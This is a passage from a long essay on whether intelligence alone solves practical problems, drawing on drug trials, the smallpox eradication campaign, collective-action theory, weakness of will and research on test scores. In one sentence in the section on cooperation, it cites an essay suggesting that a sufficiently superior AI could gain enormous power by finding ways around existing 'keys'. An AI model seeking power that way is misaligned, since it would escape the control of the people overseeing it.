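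The trials are this large because fractures are rare. Suppose 5,000 women take a drug, another 5,000 take a placebo, and 1 per cent of untreated women break a bone each year. If the drug prevents 30 per cent of fractures, then after one year we would expect about 50 fractures in the placebo group and 35 in the drug group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. After three years we would expect about 150 and 105, and chance would produce that gap only about one time in 200. Researchers have to wait for enough fractures to occur, however confident they are beforehand that the drug works.

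A better drug could be tested faster, though. If it prevented 90 per cent of fractures, we would expect about 50 fractures without the drug and 5 with it after a single year, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance. Amodei similarly argues in his essay that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. He notes that regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. Teslo accepts that researchers can stop a trial early when a drug is overwhelmingly effective, but doesn't think this will solve the problem in general.

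So intelligence can shorten a trial by finding a much more effective drug, but only if such a drug exists and can be found. Teslo thinks finding one will require more data from people, because AI systems for drug design have been trained mostly on data from animals and cells in dishes, which often predict poorly how patients will respond. The human data come from small early trials. Researchers will therefore have to run more of these trials before better AI can make trials more successful, and the speed of the trials limits how quickly this cycle can go.

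Researchers can sometimes avoid waiting for fractures by measuring something that changes sooner, such as bone density, but they first have to show that this early sign reliably predicts what happens to patients later. Showing this for bone density took 12 years, though Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and slow procedures more than the science. Side effects are harder to detect early. If a drug begins to damage the liver only after three years of use, a one-year trial can't reveal it unless researchers already know an earlier sign of the damage, which they would probably have learned from patients whom doctors had followed for longer.

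## When the solution is known and the problem remains

A medicine that has passed its trials still has to reach the people who need it, and this can take far longer than the trials did. According to the World Health Organization (WHO), the English doctor Edward Jenner created the smallpox vaccine in 1796 and predicted that vaccination would wipe the disease out. In 1967 smallpox still infected 10 to 15 million people a year and probably killed at least 1.5 million of them. WHO began an intensified campaign that year, the last natural case occurred in 1977, and WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

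### What eradication took besides a vaccine

Jenner's smallpox vaccine worked, but the liquid form lost its strength within days unless it was kept cold. In the 1950s, Leslie Collier of the Lister Institute in England found a way to freeze-dry it on a large scale. Healio (2013) reports that the dried vaccine survived more than a month at 100°F (38°C). But laboratories still had to make it properly. *Smallpox Vaccine and Vaccination in the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme*, a chapter of WHO's official history of the campaign, reports that when WHO surveyed laboratories in 1967, only 16 of the 59 that replied could report that all their recent batches withstood heat.

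Vaccinators also got a better tool. Benjamin Rubin, who worked for the American vaccine maker Wyeth, ground down the eye of a sewing needle to leave two prongs. When a vaccinator dipped the needle, the prongs held a droplet of vaccine that was only a quarter of the usual amount. WHO's staff found that pricking the skin with this needle worked at least as well as scratching it, and that people who could not read learned the technique easily. Wyeth waived its royalties for WHO, which bought about 50 million needles, costing $250,000 at the 1970 price. A version of the idea dated from 1817, when a writer named Moore recommended a lancet with a slit like a pen's.

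Another idea changed whom the teams vaccinated. Most countries had tried to vaccinate everybody, but smallpox kept spreading in India, Indonesia and Pakistan even though more than three-quarters of people there were at least partly immune. Field staff found that a patient usually infected only a few close contacts, and about two weeks passed between successive cases. A single chain of infection therefore produced at least 25 cases a year, so a country with 500 cases a year had at most 20 chains. A few teams could trace them, isolate the patients and vaccinate the people nearby.

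Another chapter, *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, describes how programme directors were slow to accept this tactic even after colleagues had shown that it worked. A. R. Rao used it to stop smallpox in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, and in 1968 and 1969 he enthusiastically told the directors of other states about it. None of them adopted it. India adopted the tactic nationally in 1973 and had no more smallpox two years later.

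Money was another obstacle. WHO's member states voted unanimously in 1959 to eradicate smallpox, but set aside no special funds. Until 1966 WHO had at most one medical officer at headquarters and four or five in the field working on it. Brazil and many African countries declined to start vaccination programmes, according to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*. In 1966 the member states agreed, by a very narrow margin, to provide $2.4 million a year. *Lessons and Benefits*, the official history's closing chapter, describes this sum as small compared with the need but essential to success. In western and central Africa, for example, governments paid their own staff and the United States covered nearly all other costs, but not petrol or vehicle repairs. Small WHO grants for these allowed the work to start.

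WHO also needed the agreement of governments it could not command. Its staff pleaded with officials and, when that failed, sometimes with heads of state. It helped that the United States and the Soviet Union both backed the campaign, as *Rethinking malaria* points out.

Eradicating smallpox took new ideas (the dried vaccine, the forked needle and the tactic of containing outbreaks) as well as money, petrol, votes and officials willing to change their methods. Neither the ideas nor the other resources could do much alone. In the early 1960s several countries reported vaccinating half or more of their people every year, but this achieved little because the vaccine was poor and nobody supervised the work. WHO's smallpox budget in those years was only about $100,000 a year, according to Origins, an online history magazine. The share of the world's people living in places with smallpox fell from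 59 to 31 per cent, but the remaining countries were the hardest to clear of the disease.

More intelligence would probably have ended smallpox sooner. Tracing a chain of infection requires no modern technology, and a cleverer doctor might have thought of it in 1850. But that doctor's vaccine would have spoiled in the heat, and the doctor, like Rao, would have had to convince other people. Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate. No animals carried it, one attack gave nearly lifelong immunity, and villagers could recognize the rash themselves.

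### Ten people and a fund

The campaign to eradicate smallpox cost about $300 million over 13 years, while protecting Americans from the disease cost about $150 million in 1968 alone. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, estimates that the worldwide benefits were more than 400 times the costs. But the campaign kept running short of money, and Barrett concludes that eradication "very nearly failed". In February 1976, when Ethiopia was the only country with known cases, the campaign's head, Donald Henderson, wrote that he could not pay for the work there beyond April or May.

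A group can fail to do what would benefit all its members even if every one of them reasons perfectly. Suppose ten people may each pay 10 into a fund, and each payment gives a benefit of 2 to everyone in the group, including the payer. If k of the others pay, a member ends up with

2k by not paying, or 2(k + 1) − 10 = 2k − 8 by paying.

Paying therefore leaves a member 8 worse off, whatever the others do. If the members care only about their own gains, nobody pays and everyone gets nothing. If all ten had paid, each would have received 20 and gained 10. Making them more intelligent would not help, because they have already found the best means to their separate goals.

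Economists call this the free-rider problem. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that members of a large group will generally not act in their common interest unless somebody compels them or rewards those who take part. Small groups may do better, especially if one member gains enough to pay the whole cost alone.

Some philosophers think that ten people who knew they all reasoned in exactly the same way should pay, since each could expect the others to reach the same decision. This resembles the argument for taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, and it is just as controversial. The argument would not help most real groups, because their members don't know that they all reason alike.

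Some joint projects are easier. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes cases where the result depends on everyone's total effort from cases where it depends on whoever does least. Eradicating a disease is closer to the second, because one infected country can reinfect its neighbours. Suppose now that each of the ten members gets 20 if all of them pay 10, and nothing otherwise. A member who expects the other nine to pay gains 10 by paying too, while a member who expects even one refusal would lose 10 by paying. The members only have to trust one another to pay. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* describes a harder version, in which the last country gains too little from eliminating a disease to do so unless the others offer it something.

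According to Barrett, theory suggests that free riding should not have threatened smallpox eradication or its financing. Once vaccination stopped, the United States saved as much as its entire contribution every 26 days. It would have profited even if it had paid for the whole campaign, which is Olson's most favourable case. *Lessons and Benefits* gives a more ordinary explanation for the funding shortage. Governments planned only three to five years ahead, and most lost interest after five or six. Patients also thank politicians for hospitals, while successful prevention shows up only in statistics. Some of these governments therefore failed to pursue even their own interests.

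### When people disagree about the goal

The ten people all want the fund to succeed, but often solving one side's problem creates a problem for the other. If two families want the last place at a nursery school, either could get it, but not both. Making both families cleverer will improve their applications, but one child will still be left without a place unless somebody finds a second one.

The smallpox campaign had conflicts like this among people who were supposed to be on the same side. In India, the eradication teams wanted to hear about every case, but health units hid cases because supervisors treated a reported case as evidence that the local vaccinators had done a bad job. Families hid sick relatives because officials might force them into hospital. Health workers from other programmes, who travelled from village to village, also reported few cases until the campaign offered a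 reward.

People may also disagree about what counts as success. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, called many public policy problems "wicked", unlike "tame" ones such as solving an equation. They argued that a society with many different values has no undisputed public good, so its social problems have no definitive and objective answers.

Suppose a town has too much traffic in its centre. Residents want quiet, shopkeepers want parking for their customers, and bus passengers want to get to work faster. If the council closes the main street to cars, residents may say the problem is solved while shopkeepers say it has got worse. An intelligent planner can predict what the closure will do to noise, sales and bus times, but cannot find the best means until somebody decides which goal to pursue.

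Planning can still be useful if Rittel and Webber are right. A planner can rule out schemes that everyone would dislike, and may think of one that nearly everyone can accept. Eradicating smallpox was a less wicked problem because it had a clear target, no cases anywhere. Even so, before 1967 most programmes measured progress by counting vaccinations. *Lessons and Benefits* regards the switch to a target of zero cases as the most important difference between the intensified campaign and earlier efforts.

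### Knowing what to do and not doing it

Sometimes a person knows how to achieve a goal, has everything they need and depends on nobody else, but still doesn't act. Philosophers call this weakness of will. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that anyone knowingly chooses the worse of two options, so anyone who seems to must have misjudged them. Aristotle replied that this plainly contradicts what we observe.

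Salamon (2010), in *Humans are not automatically strategic*, describes a man who wants more than anything to be a great comedian and who trains by watching old Garfield cartoons. Salamon compares him to an eight-year-old taking a calculus test. The child can fail without secretly wanting to, because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides the child to the right ones. Likewise, most things people could do would barely advance their goals. Salamon lists steps people don't take automatically, such as asking what they are trying to achieve, deciding how they would know if they had achieved it, finding out how others did it, and testing unfamiliar methods. For example, many people who type for hours every day use two fingers and never try a typing course.

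The two-finger typist has not looked for a better method. Someone who has taken a touch-typing course and knows the method is faster, but goes back to two fingers out of habit, has a different problem. Salamon's explanation is that people's verbal reasoning is much better at abstract thought than their motivational systems are. For example, a visitor to a tall building can be sure that its glass floor is safe and still be afraid to step on it.

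Impatience can have the same effect. Suppose the comedian values a reward at its size divided by (1 + the number of days he must wait for it). An evening of cartoons gives him a reward of 10 at once, and an evening of practice gives him a reward of 20 when he performs three days later. Ten days beforehand, the cartoons are worth 10/11, or about 0.9, and the practice is worth 20/14, or about 1.4, so he plans to practise. When the evening comes, the cartoons are worth 10 and the practice only 20/4 = 5, so he watches cartoons. He has changed his mind without learning anything new or making a mistake in arithmetic. Psychologists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. If he had discounted rewards by a fixed percentage per day, he would not have changed his mind.

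Someone who knows the best means to their goal and doesn't choose it is to that extent instrumentally irrational, but may still be excellent at finding means. The usual definition of intelligence treats finding means and choosing them as one ability, although a person can have one without the other. If intelligence is only the ability to find means, a weak-willed person can be as intelligent as anyone, and their problem can remain unsolved because they lack something else.

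The comedian may simply prefer cartoons, whatever he says about his ambitions, in which case he is getting what he wants and nothing has gone wrong. But this doesn't explain why people regret such evenings, or why they go to some trouble to prevent them, for example by giving a friend the television cable until after the performance. People who go to this trouble to restrict their own future choices seem to have a goal that they don't trust themselves to pursue.

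The friend with the cable also shows how intelligence can help. People who can predict their own lapses can plan for them, and Salamon recommends training one's motivations in this way. But people don't do this training automatically either. One reader complained that Salamon's audience enjoyed analysing such failures more than the boring work of correcting them. A follow-up from May 2026, *Humans are not automatically strategic inner work edition*, describes the same pattern in people trying to improve their own minds.

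### Cannot and will not

Could the comedian have practised? Political philosophers ask a similar question about whole societies when they discuss which reforms are feasible. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith say that something is feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about. Lawford-Smith (2011) points out that if abstract possibility were enough, nearly every anarchist or communist utopia would count as feasible.

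Being unlikely does not make something infeasible, though. To use David Estlund's example, almost anyone could dance like a chicken in front of their boss, but hardly anyone ever will. In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood discusses a proposal he made with Geoffrey Brennan that something is feasible for people who would be reasonably likely to succeed if they tried. The chicken dance passes this test, but abolishing recreational drugs does not, because a government that tried would almost certainly fail.

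By the same test, the comedian could have practised but didn't. Southwood thinks other cases are harder. In one hypothetical case, the swimmer Michael Phelps has a jellyfish phobia so severe that he cannot bring himself to enter the water to save someone, although the jellyfish are harmless. He would easily succeed if he tried, but he is in some sense incapable of trying. Philosophers disagree about whether the rescue is feasible for him.

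Each of the ten people can pay into the fund, and the fund would succeed if they all tried. But Southwood notes that even if every member of a group can do their part, it doesn't follow that they can work together in the way success requires.

The distinction between "cannot" and "will not" matters most when we decide what to ask of people. A rich government that could have paid for the smallpox campaign but refused can't excuse itself by calling the campaign infeasible. The distinction matters much less when we predict whether a problem will be solved, since a vaccine that nobody will pay for protects no one. One person's unwillingness may also limit what others can do. In 1976, the donor governments were unwilling to give more, so Henderson could not pay his staff in Ethiopia.

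### Is cooperation just another means to find?

Someone who thinks intelligence is enough can reply that working out how to overcome other people's unwillingness is also a problem of finding means, so a sufficiently intelligent agent would find the right argument, bribe, threat or contract.

This reply is right about a lot. The campaign's reward for reporting smallpox was a clever answer to a conflict of interest. Henderson's unit also managed money cleverly. When WHO's African office failed to spend its smallpox budget in 1967, the unit used the leftover money to cover bills it had already paid from a special account. Unlike the ordinary budget, that account could carry a balance into the next year, so the unit gained an emergency reserve. It did much the same nearly every year afterwards.

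Diplomats have also changed the incentives that countries face. According to *Earth stewardship*, the threat of trade restrictions helped make the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, worth joining. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* mentions two other advantages of the treaty: substitutes for the banned chemicals were available, and most countries expected to gain more than they paid.

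The ten people with the fund could try something similar, such as a contract under which everyone pays, but only if all ten sign. Signing then seems safe, since a member who signs gains 10 if the others do too and loses nothing if they don't. But if one member refuses, the other nine could still make a smaller agreement. Each of them would gain 18 − 10 = 8, while the member who refused would get 18 without paying. Everyone would therefore like to be the one who stays out. An agreement benefits those who sign it as long as there are at least six of them, so up to four people can hope to benefit without paying.

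The nine could threaten to abandon the whole project if anyone refuses. But if they are known to be rational, nobody will believe they would give up 8 each out of spite. They would have to bind themselves to the threat beforehand, though the tenth member can act first by publicly swearing never to sign, and greater intelligence helps both sides.

A fine of more than 8 for not paying would solve the problem. But somebody has to collect it, and paying the collector is another contribution that each member would rather leave to the others. Groups that already have a court or a government can use it to enforce payment, which is why citizens pay taxes. A group without one would have to create it, and knowing that it would help is not enough to do that.

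*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an online essay, explains this by comparing power to a key. A billionaire can move a fortune by signing a cheque because banks have agreed to honour that signature. Someone without the key can sometimes find another way in, as a hacker does, and the essay describes intelligence as the ability to do this. It suggests that a sufficiently superior AI could gain enormous power this way, but that probably no individual human has ever made so large and sudden a jump.

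Henderson did not always find a way around obstacles. By 1970 the Americas had more smallpox money than they could use, while Africa and Asia had too little. His staff spent the year working out a better division with WHO's regional offices. The plan was sound, but WHO's Director-General would not approve it, so the money stayed where it was. Perhaps some argument would have changed his mind. If so, the problem was solvable in principle, just as the safe could have been opened with the right six-digit code.

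Persuasion also failed with many Amhara in the highlands of Ethiopia. They had a mild form of smallpox and did not fear it, and neither their religious leaders nor government officials could talk them into vaccination. Large numbers refused even when the teams offered medicines for other diseases to those who accepted. But enough people agreed, and the villages were far enough apart, that smallpox gradually died out there.

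## What test scores and comparisons between species show

The smallpox campaign happened only once, so nobody can say how much sooner a cleverer staff would have finished it. But psychologists can compare thousands of people who do similar work, and for a century they have studied whether those who score higher on intelligence tests do it better. Tested cognitive ability is neither skill at finding means nor success, so the results bear on the definition only indirectly. Unlike most practical problems, a typical test question takes a minute or two, has one right answer, and comes with all the information needed to find it. Other people compare species instead, since human beings have done things that no other animal has.

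### Test scores and job performance

In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarized 85 years of research on how to choose employees. They estimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51, on a scale where 0 means that test scores don't help predict performance and 1 means that they predict it perfectly. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, lowered the estimate to 0.31. They used almost entirely the same data but objected to the way earlier researchers had corrected it.

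Schmidt and Hunter's figure came from studies by the US Employment Service of jobs of medium complexity. Test scores in these studies had an average correlation of 0.28 with supervisors' ratings. But supervisors are unreliable judges, and two of them rating the same worker agree only moderately, with a correlation of about 0.60. To estimate how well the tests would predict a perfectly reliable rating, Hunter divided by the square root of that number:

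0.28 / √0.60 = 0.36.

Hunter then raised the result by another 42 per cent, to 0.51, to allow for range restriction. Suppose one standard deviation of test ability (15 points on an IQ scale) adds ten sales a week to a salesperson's total. Everything else, such as charm, effort and the weather, adds variation with a standard deviation of 30 sales. Statisticians measure variation by the square of the standard deviation, so ability contributes 10² = 100 and everything else contributes 30² = 900. Ability then accounts for a tenth of the variation, and its correlation with sales is √0.1, or about 0.32.

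Suppose the firm has hired people with similar scores, so that their scores spread half as widely. Ability then contributes 5² = 25 to the variation in sales, less than 3 per cent of the total, and the correlation falls to 0.16. Each point of ability still adds as many sales, but the salespeople differ less in ability. Anyone who studied only these employees would have to correct the correlation upwards to learn how well the test would predict sales among all the applicants.

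Hunter's correction assumed that applicants' scores spread 1.5 times as widely as those of people already in the job. Sackett and colleagues point out that the employers in these studies had hired people using interviews and other methods rather than the test. None of these methods seems to have a correlation with test scores much above 0.50, so hiring by them usually narrows the spread of scores by less than 10 per cent. To narrow it as much as Hunter assumed, a method would need a correlation with the test of at least 0.80. Sackett and colleagues therefore dropped the correction, added newer American studies and two reviews of European ones, and found an average correlation of 0.31 between test scores and job performance.

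A correlation of 0.31 means that scores account for about a tenth of the variation in performance, because 0.31² is roughly 0.10. The last column of the table gives the chance that the higher scorer of two workers also performs better, if both scores and performance follow a bell curve.

| Estimate | Correlation | Share of variation | Higher scorer does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter | 0.51 | 26% | 67% |
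| Sackett and colleagues | 0.31 | 10% | 60% |
| Studies since 2000 | 0.22 | 5% | 57% |

The last row comes from *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), which combines 153 samples totaling 40,740 people.

Some critics think Hunter's correction was right. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) answered them in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* by repeating Hunter's analysis on the Employment Service's newer studies, which cover about 38,000 people. In these studies, applicants' scores spread only 6 per cent more widely than employees' scores. Other researchers had re-examined the older studies and found a smaller difference in spread than Hunter did. Their estimate would raise the figure for those studies from 0.32 to only about 0.37.

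A better objection, which Cucina and Hayes make in *Rumors of general mental ability’s demise are the next red herring* (2023), is that supervisors' ratings are a poor measure of how well people work, because they also reflect office politics and how often the supervisor is there to see the work. Test scores had a correlation of 0.49 with how well people carried out their job tasks in front of an examiner, compared with 0.27 for ratings in a similar group of studies. In US Army research, scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers, but 0.63 with a measure of technical skill. That measure included written tests of job knowledge, though, so the correlation was partly between one test and another.

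Sackett and colleagues accept much of this and say that their 0.31 applies only to supervisors' ratings. They have also argued that hands-on tests measure the best a worker can do, while ratings measure what the worker usually does. Cucina and Hayes doubt that the difference is so clear. If the difference is real, test scores are better at predicting whether people can do a job than whether they do it. For example, a typist may have learned a faster method but not use it.

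Tests also seem to predict performance less well than they used to. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, compared 649 correlations from four periods. At the extremes, test scores accounted for 42.3 per cent of the variation in performance by the old corrected figures and 2.6 per cent by recent ones. Steel and Fariborzi attribute the drop to education, because more people have degrees and employers ask for them, so the applicants for any one job have become more alike. As with the firm whose salespeople were similar, this doesn't imply that thinking has become less useful at work. The argument about the right figure has continued, and Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) have published a defence of the tests.

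Even the highest of these estimates leaves most of the variation to other factors, some of which are noise or luck. But the share of variation a trait explains doesn't measure how much the work depends on that trait. Every salesperson needs a working heart, for example, but hearts explain almost none of the variation in sales because everyone in the study has one.

### The highest earners

Intelligence may not be most of what success requires, since in one Swedish study the highest earners were not, on average, the most intelligent. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 men with their scores on a compulsory test for military service. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, a score that about one man in six exceeds.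 The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. According to Fortune (2023), the researchers thought family resources or luck were more likely than ability to explain extreme success.

The economist Marko Terviö looked for the same plateau in Finland, which also tests its conscripts, and did not find it. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023) reports that the Finnish and Swedish curves look remarkably similar for the lower nine-tenths of earners. Among the top tenth, the Swedish curve flattens while the Finnish one steepens. Terviö calls the reason a mystery. A later study with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg covered over 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway, and again found the steepest rise at the top. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes that study's main result, that the top 1 per cent of earners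 score on average one standard deviation above median earners.

So the shape of the curve near the top differs among the three countries, but its height is roughly the same. A typical top earner is clearly brighter than average but not a genius. In Finland, 29 per cent of the top 1 per cent of earners were in the highest of the army's nine score bands. Very low scores are almost absent among top earners, while some men with high scores earn very little. This pattern would be expected if high earnings usually require a fair amount of tested ability along with other things. The Finnish army also gives a personality test, with 218 yes-or-no questions about traits such as self-confidence and the wish to lead, and its scores rise with earnings in nearly the same way.

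The plateau is easy to misread because the Swedish study measured how able the rich are, not how much ability helps people to become rich. Suppose that one man in a hundred is brilliant, and that 10 per cent of brilliant men become rich, compared with 1 per cent of the others. Brilliance then makes a man ten times as likely to become rich, yet more than nine out of ten rich men are not brilliant, because there are so many more of the others. Patel's remark that the physicists are not running the world also ignores how few physicists there are. When Terviö grouped Finnish men by test score instead, average earnings rose across the whole range of scores, and slightly faster at the top.

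Earnings are also a poor measure of whether people achieve their goals, since many clever people want something other than money. The psychologist David Lubinski, who has spent much of his career following very able children into adulthood, looks at other outcomes too. His *Education, intelligence, placement, and selection* (2025) describes 12-year-olds who take the SAT, the American college entrance test. Those who score as well as the average college-bound 17- or 18-year-old can learn a year-long school course in three weeks, and they later earn doctorates at 10 times the usual rate. Those who score as well as the top 5 per cent of those older students learn twice as much in that time and earn doctorates at 20 times the usual rate.

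The top 1 per cent of people cover more than a third of the range of ability, and differences within that group still matter. Even among people with the same degree from equally prestigious universities, those with higher childhood scores were more likely to produce creative work decades later. Lubinski concludes that "there is no ability-limiting threshold", though many other factors also count.

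These results are strong evidence against the popular idea that extra intelligence stops helping beyond some modest level. They are weaker evidence on whether intelligence is enough to solve practical problems. The children earned doctorates at ten or twenty times the usual rate, but the usual rate is only one or two people in a hundred. Most of them therefore did not earn one, though many presumably never wanted to. Writing papers and filing patents also depend on thinking more than most activities do.

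### Running a simulated town

Some psychologists thought that neither answering test questions nor earning a salary was much like solving a practical problem, so they simulated practical problems for people to solve. In an experiment published in 1983, Dietrich Dörner and colleagues in Germany made each of 48 participants the mayor of a simulated town called Lohhausen, which had about 3,700 inhabitants and owned a watch factory. A computer model with some 2,000 connected variables simulated the town. The participants ran it for ten simulated years over eight sessions, with nearly dictatorial powers over matters such as taxes, wages and housing. Their only instruction was to look after the town's welfare in the near and distant future.

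Some mayors made the town prosper and others ruined it, but their intelligence test scores had almost no relation to how well they did. The good mayors made more decisions, asked why things happened and not just what was happening, and checked their guesses. The bad ones switched from topic to topic or became absorbed in one small matter.

Many readers concluded too hastily from this that intelligence tests are useless for real problems. Each person governed the town once, and one run may depend a good deal on luck. Suppose only a quarter of the variation in the mayors' results reflected lasting differences in skill. A true correlation of 0.43 would then show up as about 0.22, and with only 48 people, chance can easily shift a correlation by 0.2 in either direction.

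The mayors also had to discover for themselves how the town worked, whereas a test question includes all the information needed to answer it. In 1981, Wiebke Putz-Osterloh and Gerd Lüer had participants run a simulated tailor's workshop. Test scores predicted success when participants had a diagram of how the workshop's variables were connected, but hardly at all when they didn't. Later attempts to replicate this had mixed results. If the 1981 finding is right, tests best predict how well people will reason from information that others have already collected.

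*Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of 0.433 between intelligence test scores and skill at solving complex problems. This means that test scores account for just under a fifth of the variation in that skill. Earlier researchers had made claims ranging from the two being completely unrelated to their being identical. The correlation hardly depended on which intelligence test the researchers used, but it did depend on the type of problem, and it was highest for the newest type.

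In that newest type, a participant spends several minutes on each of a series of small systems with a few dials and a few outcomes. The participant first turns the dials to see what they do and then tries to reach a set of target values. The score depends much less on luck with many systems than with one town, so the higher correlation may be closer to the truth. But these systems are also more like test questions than Lohhausen was, because they are short, have exact targets, and don't require anyone to decide what a prosperous town would be. Part of the increase in correlation may therefore come from studying problems that are less like practical ones.

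### Errors that test scores do not predict

Keith Stanovich and Richard West studied mistakes in reasoning instead of whole problems. In one study, 150 American students read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares deeply about social justice. They judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 121 students chose it. The 29 who avoided the mistake had SAT scores 82 points higher on average than the others.

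In another version of the problem, some students judged only how likely Linda was to be a bank teller, and others judged only how likely she was to be a feminist bank teller. The second group again gave higher ratings, but this time students with high SAT scores showed the effect as strongly as the rest. Each student saw only one statement, so nothing prompted the high scorers to compare the two.

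Stanovich and West repeatedly found that test scores predict some reasoning errors much better than others. Scores predict whether people accept an invalid argument because they like its conclusion, with correlations of about 0.4 or 0.5. They also predict who always guesses red when seven cards in ten are red, which wins 70 per cent of the time, while guessing red seven times in ten wins only 58 per cent. But scores hardly predict who will keep spending on something that is failing because they have already spent money on it, or whose estimate will shift towards an irrelevant number they have just heard.

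Test scores also don't predict who will favour their own side when judging an issue. Stanovich and West told American students about a German car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78 per cent wanted to ban it from American roads. Other students read the same facts about an American car in Germany, and only about 51 per cent thought that Germany should ban it. Students with higher scores were just as biased. Two larger experiments on this bias, with a total of more than 1,400 students, gave much the same result.

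Stanovich's explanation is that to avoid such an error, a person has to know a better rule, notice that the first answer needs checking, and keep the problem in mind long enough to work it out. Tests mostly measure the last of these, because the instructions have already told everyone that there is a problem to work out. University students also differ less in ability than people in general do, which lowers all these correlations. But the same students' scores did predict other errors, so the smaller differences in ability can't be the whole explanation.

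Someone who keeps paying for a doomed project has chosen bad means to their own ends. If intelligence is skill at finding effective means, this is a failure of intelligence if they never saw that stopping would be better, although an intelligence test would not have revealed it. Because test scores leave out part of this skill, weak correlations between scores and achievement are poor evidence that the skill has little effect.

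### Rising scores and unsolved problems

Robert Sternberg, who defined successful intelligence, argues that rising IQ scores have not made societies any better at dealing with their gravest problems, such as climate change, poverty and war. Average scores rose by about 30 points in many countries during the twentieth century, which is two standard deviations and twice the advantage that top earners have today. He concludes that the tests measure the wrong thing and that we should value "adaptive intelligence", the kind that helps people and their species to survive.

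This is weak evidence. We can't tell how the problems would have gone if scores had not risen. A list of today's gravest problems also leaves out those already solved, such as smallpox, which would have been near the top in 1900. More than one child in five died before the age of five in 1950, and fewer than one in 25 do today. Higher scores may have had little to do with this progress, but anyone who blames them for the failures should also consider whether they contributed to the successes.

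It is also doubtful that people became 30 points more intelligent. James Flynn, who made the rise famous, noticed that, taken at face value, it means the average person in 1900 would score about 70 on a modern test, low enough to suggest a serious disability. Flynn thought that schooling and modern work had instead taught people to handle abstract categories, which raises test scores. Even if everyone's intelligence really had risen, it would be no surprise for countries to fail to cut emissions, because those that would rather let others pay are in the same position as the ten people with the fund.

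### Claws, guns and money

In *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argues that comparing people with one another may miss the main point, because they all have human brains. For millions of years, predators evolved sharper claws and stronger muscles while their prey evolved shells, horns and poisons. Humans came later, with soft bodies, none of these weapons or defenses, and fingers too weak to break a tree, yet they eventually walked on the Moon.

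Yudkowsky thinks people underrate intelligence because the word makes them think of a chess grandmaster with poor social skills. He counts guns and money as products of intelligence because human beings invented them, so he is unpersuaded when people object that intelligence is no match for a gun or ask where an AI would get money. He also disagrees that professional success takes more than intelligence, since charisma comes from the brain too.

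Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, adds that no amount of training would make a dog a general. Even with an army and the best teachers at the military academy, the dog would lose to any competent lieutenant, because other resources cannot make up for its inability to understand concepts such as a flank.

Both arguments are right that without minds like ours there would be no guns, vaccines or banks. In that sense, nearly all the resources that earlier sections treated as separate from intelligence depend on it, and studies of test scores cannot detect this. But the example of the dog shows only that a general needs intelligence, not that intelligence is enough. In exile on Saint Helena, Napoleon understood flanks as well as anyone alive but had no troops to command.

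The gun is also the product of other people's intelligence, which doesn't help a clever man facing a robber unless he has a gun in his hand. Producing guns also took more than intelligence. People have had brains about the size of ours for roughly 300,000 years, but they had no farms for some 96 per cent of that time, and coins and guns both appeared in the last 1 per cent. The main thing they lacked was an inheritance of discoveries and tools from earlier generations. Money depends on other people even more directly because, as Yudkowsky observes in his essay, it exists only as long as people believe in it.

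The philosopher Magnus Vinding rejects the argument from species more thoroughly in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* (2017), which disputes the claim that intelligence is the only advantage humans have over lions. A competent head on a body with no arms or legs, Vinding argues, could think of useful things to have but could not escape from a lion. Vinding attributes human success to upright walking, vocal cords, skilful hands and a brain that can absorb culture, which together let people build, over many generations, the tools that keep lions at a distance. In Vinding's view, the ability to achieve goals comes from a large set of tools, and the brain is necessary but, for nearly all purposes, not sufficient.

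Vinding counts mental abilities as tools and doubts that a single thing called intelligence underlies them. IQ is like a country's gross domestic product, a single number that predicts a lot but sums up many separate activities. Vinding thinks the world's total output would be a better guide than IQ to how many goals a randomly chosen person can achieve. That is plausible, since a person of average ability can now cross an ocean in a day, which even the most intelligent people could not do in 1700.

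Comparisons between species give some support to both Vinding and Yudkowsky. Dolphins fit Vinding's view because they have large brains and learn quickly, but they have no hands, live in water, where nothing burns, and have never built a furnace. Other species fit Yudkowsky's view. Chimpanzees have hands, parrots can pronounce words and ostriches walk on two legs, but none of them has developed much more technology than dolphins have.

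Vinding's list makes its items look more equal than they are. A brain can design a better hand, as the makers of cranes and tweezers have done, but a hand can't design anything without a brain. A head without arms might survive if it could talk and someone nearby with arms were willing to carry it. One of the people Vinding was answering said that the whole point of cognitive ability is to make the most of whatever in the environment could serve as a tool. Vinding replies that influence runs in every direction. Better materials let people harvest more energy, which leads to better knowledge and then to better materials. Both descriptions fit the history. The brain has a special place in that loop because it chooses what to try next, but it would have had little to choose from without the rest.

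### From small differences to large ones

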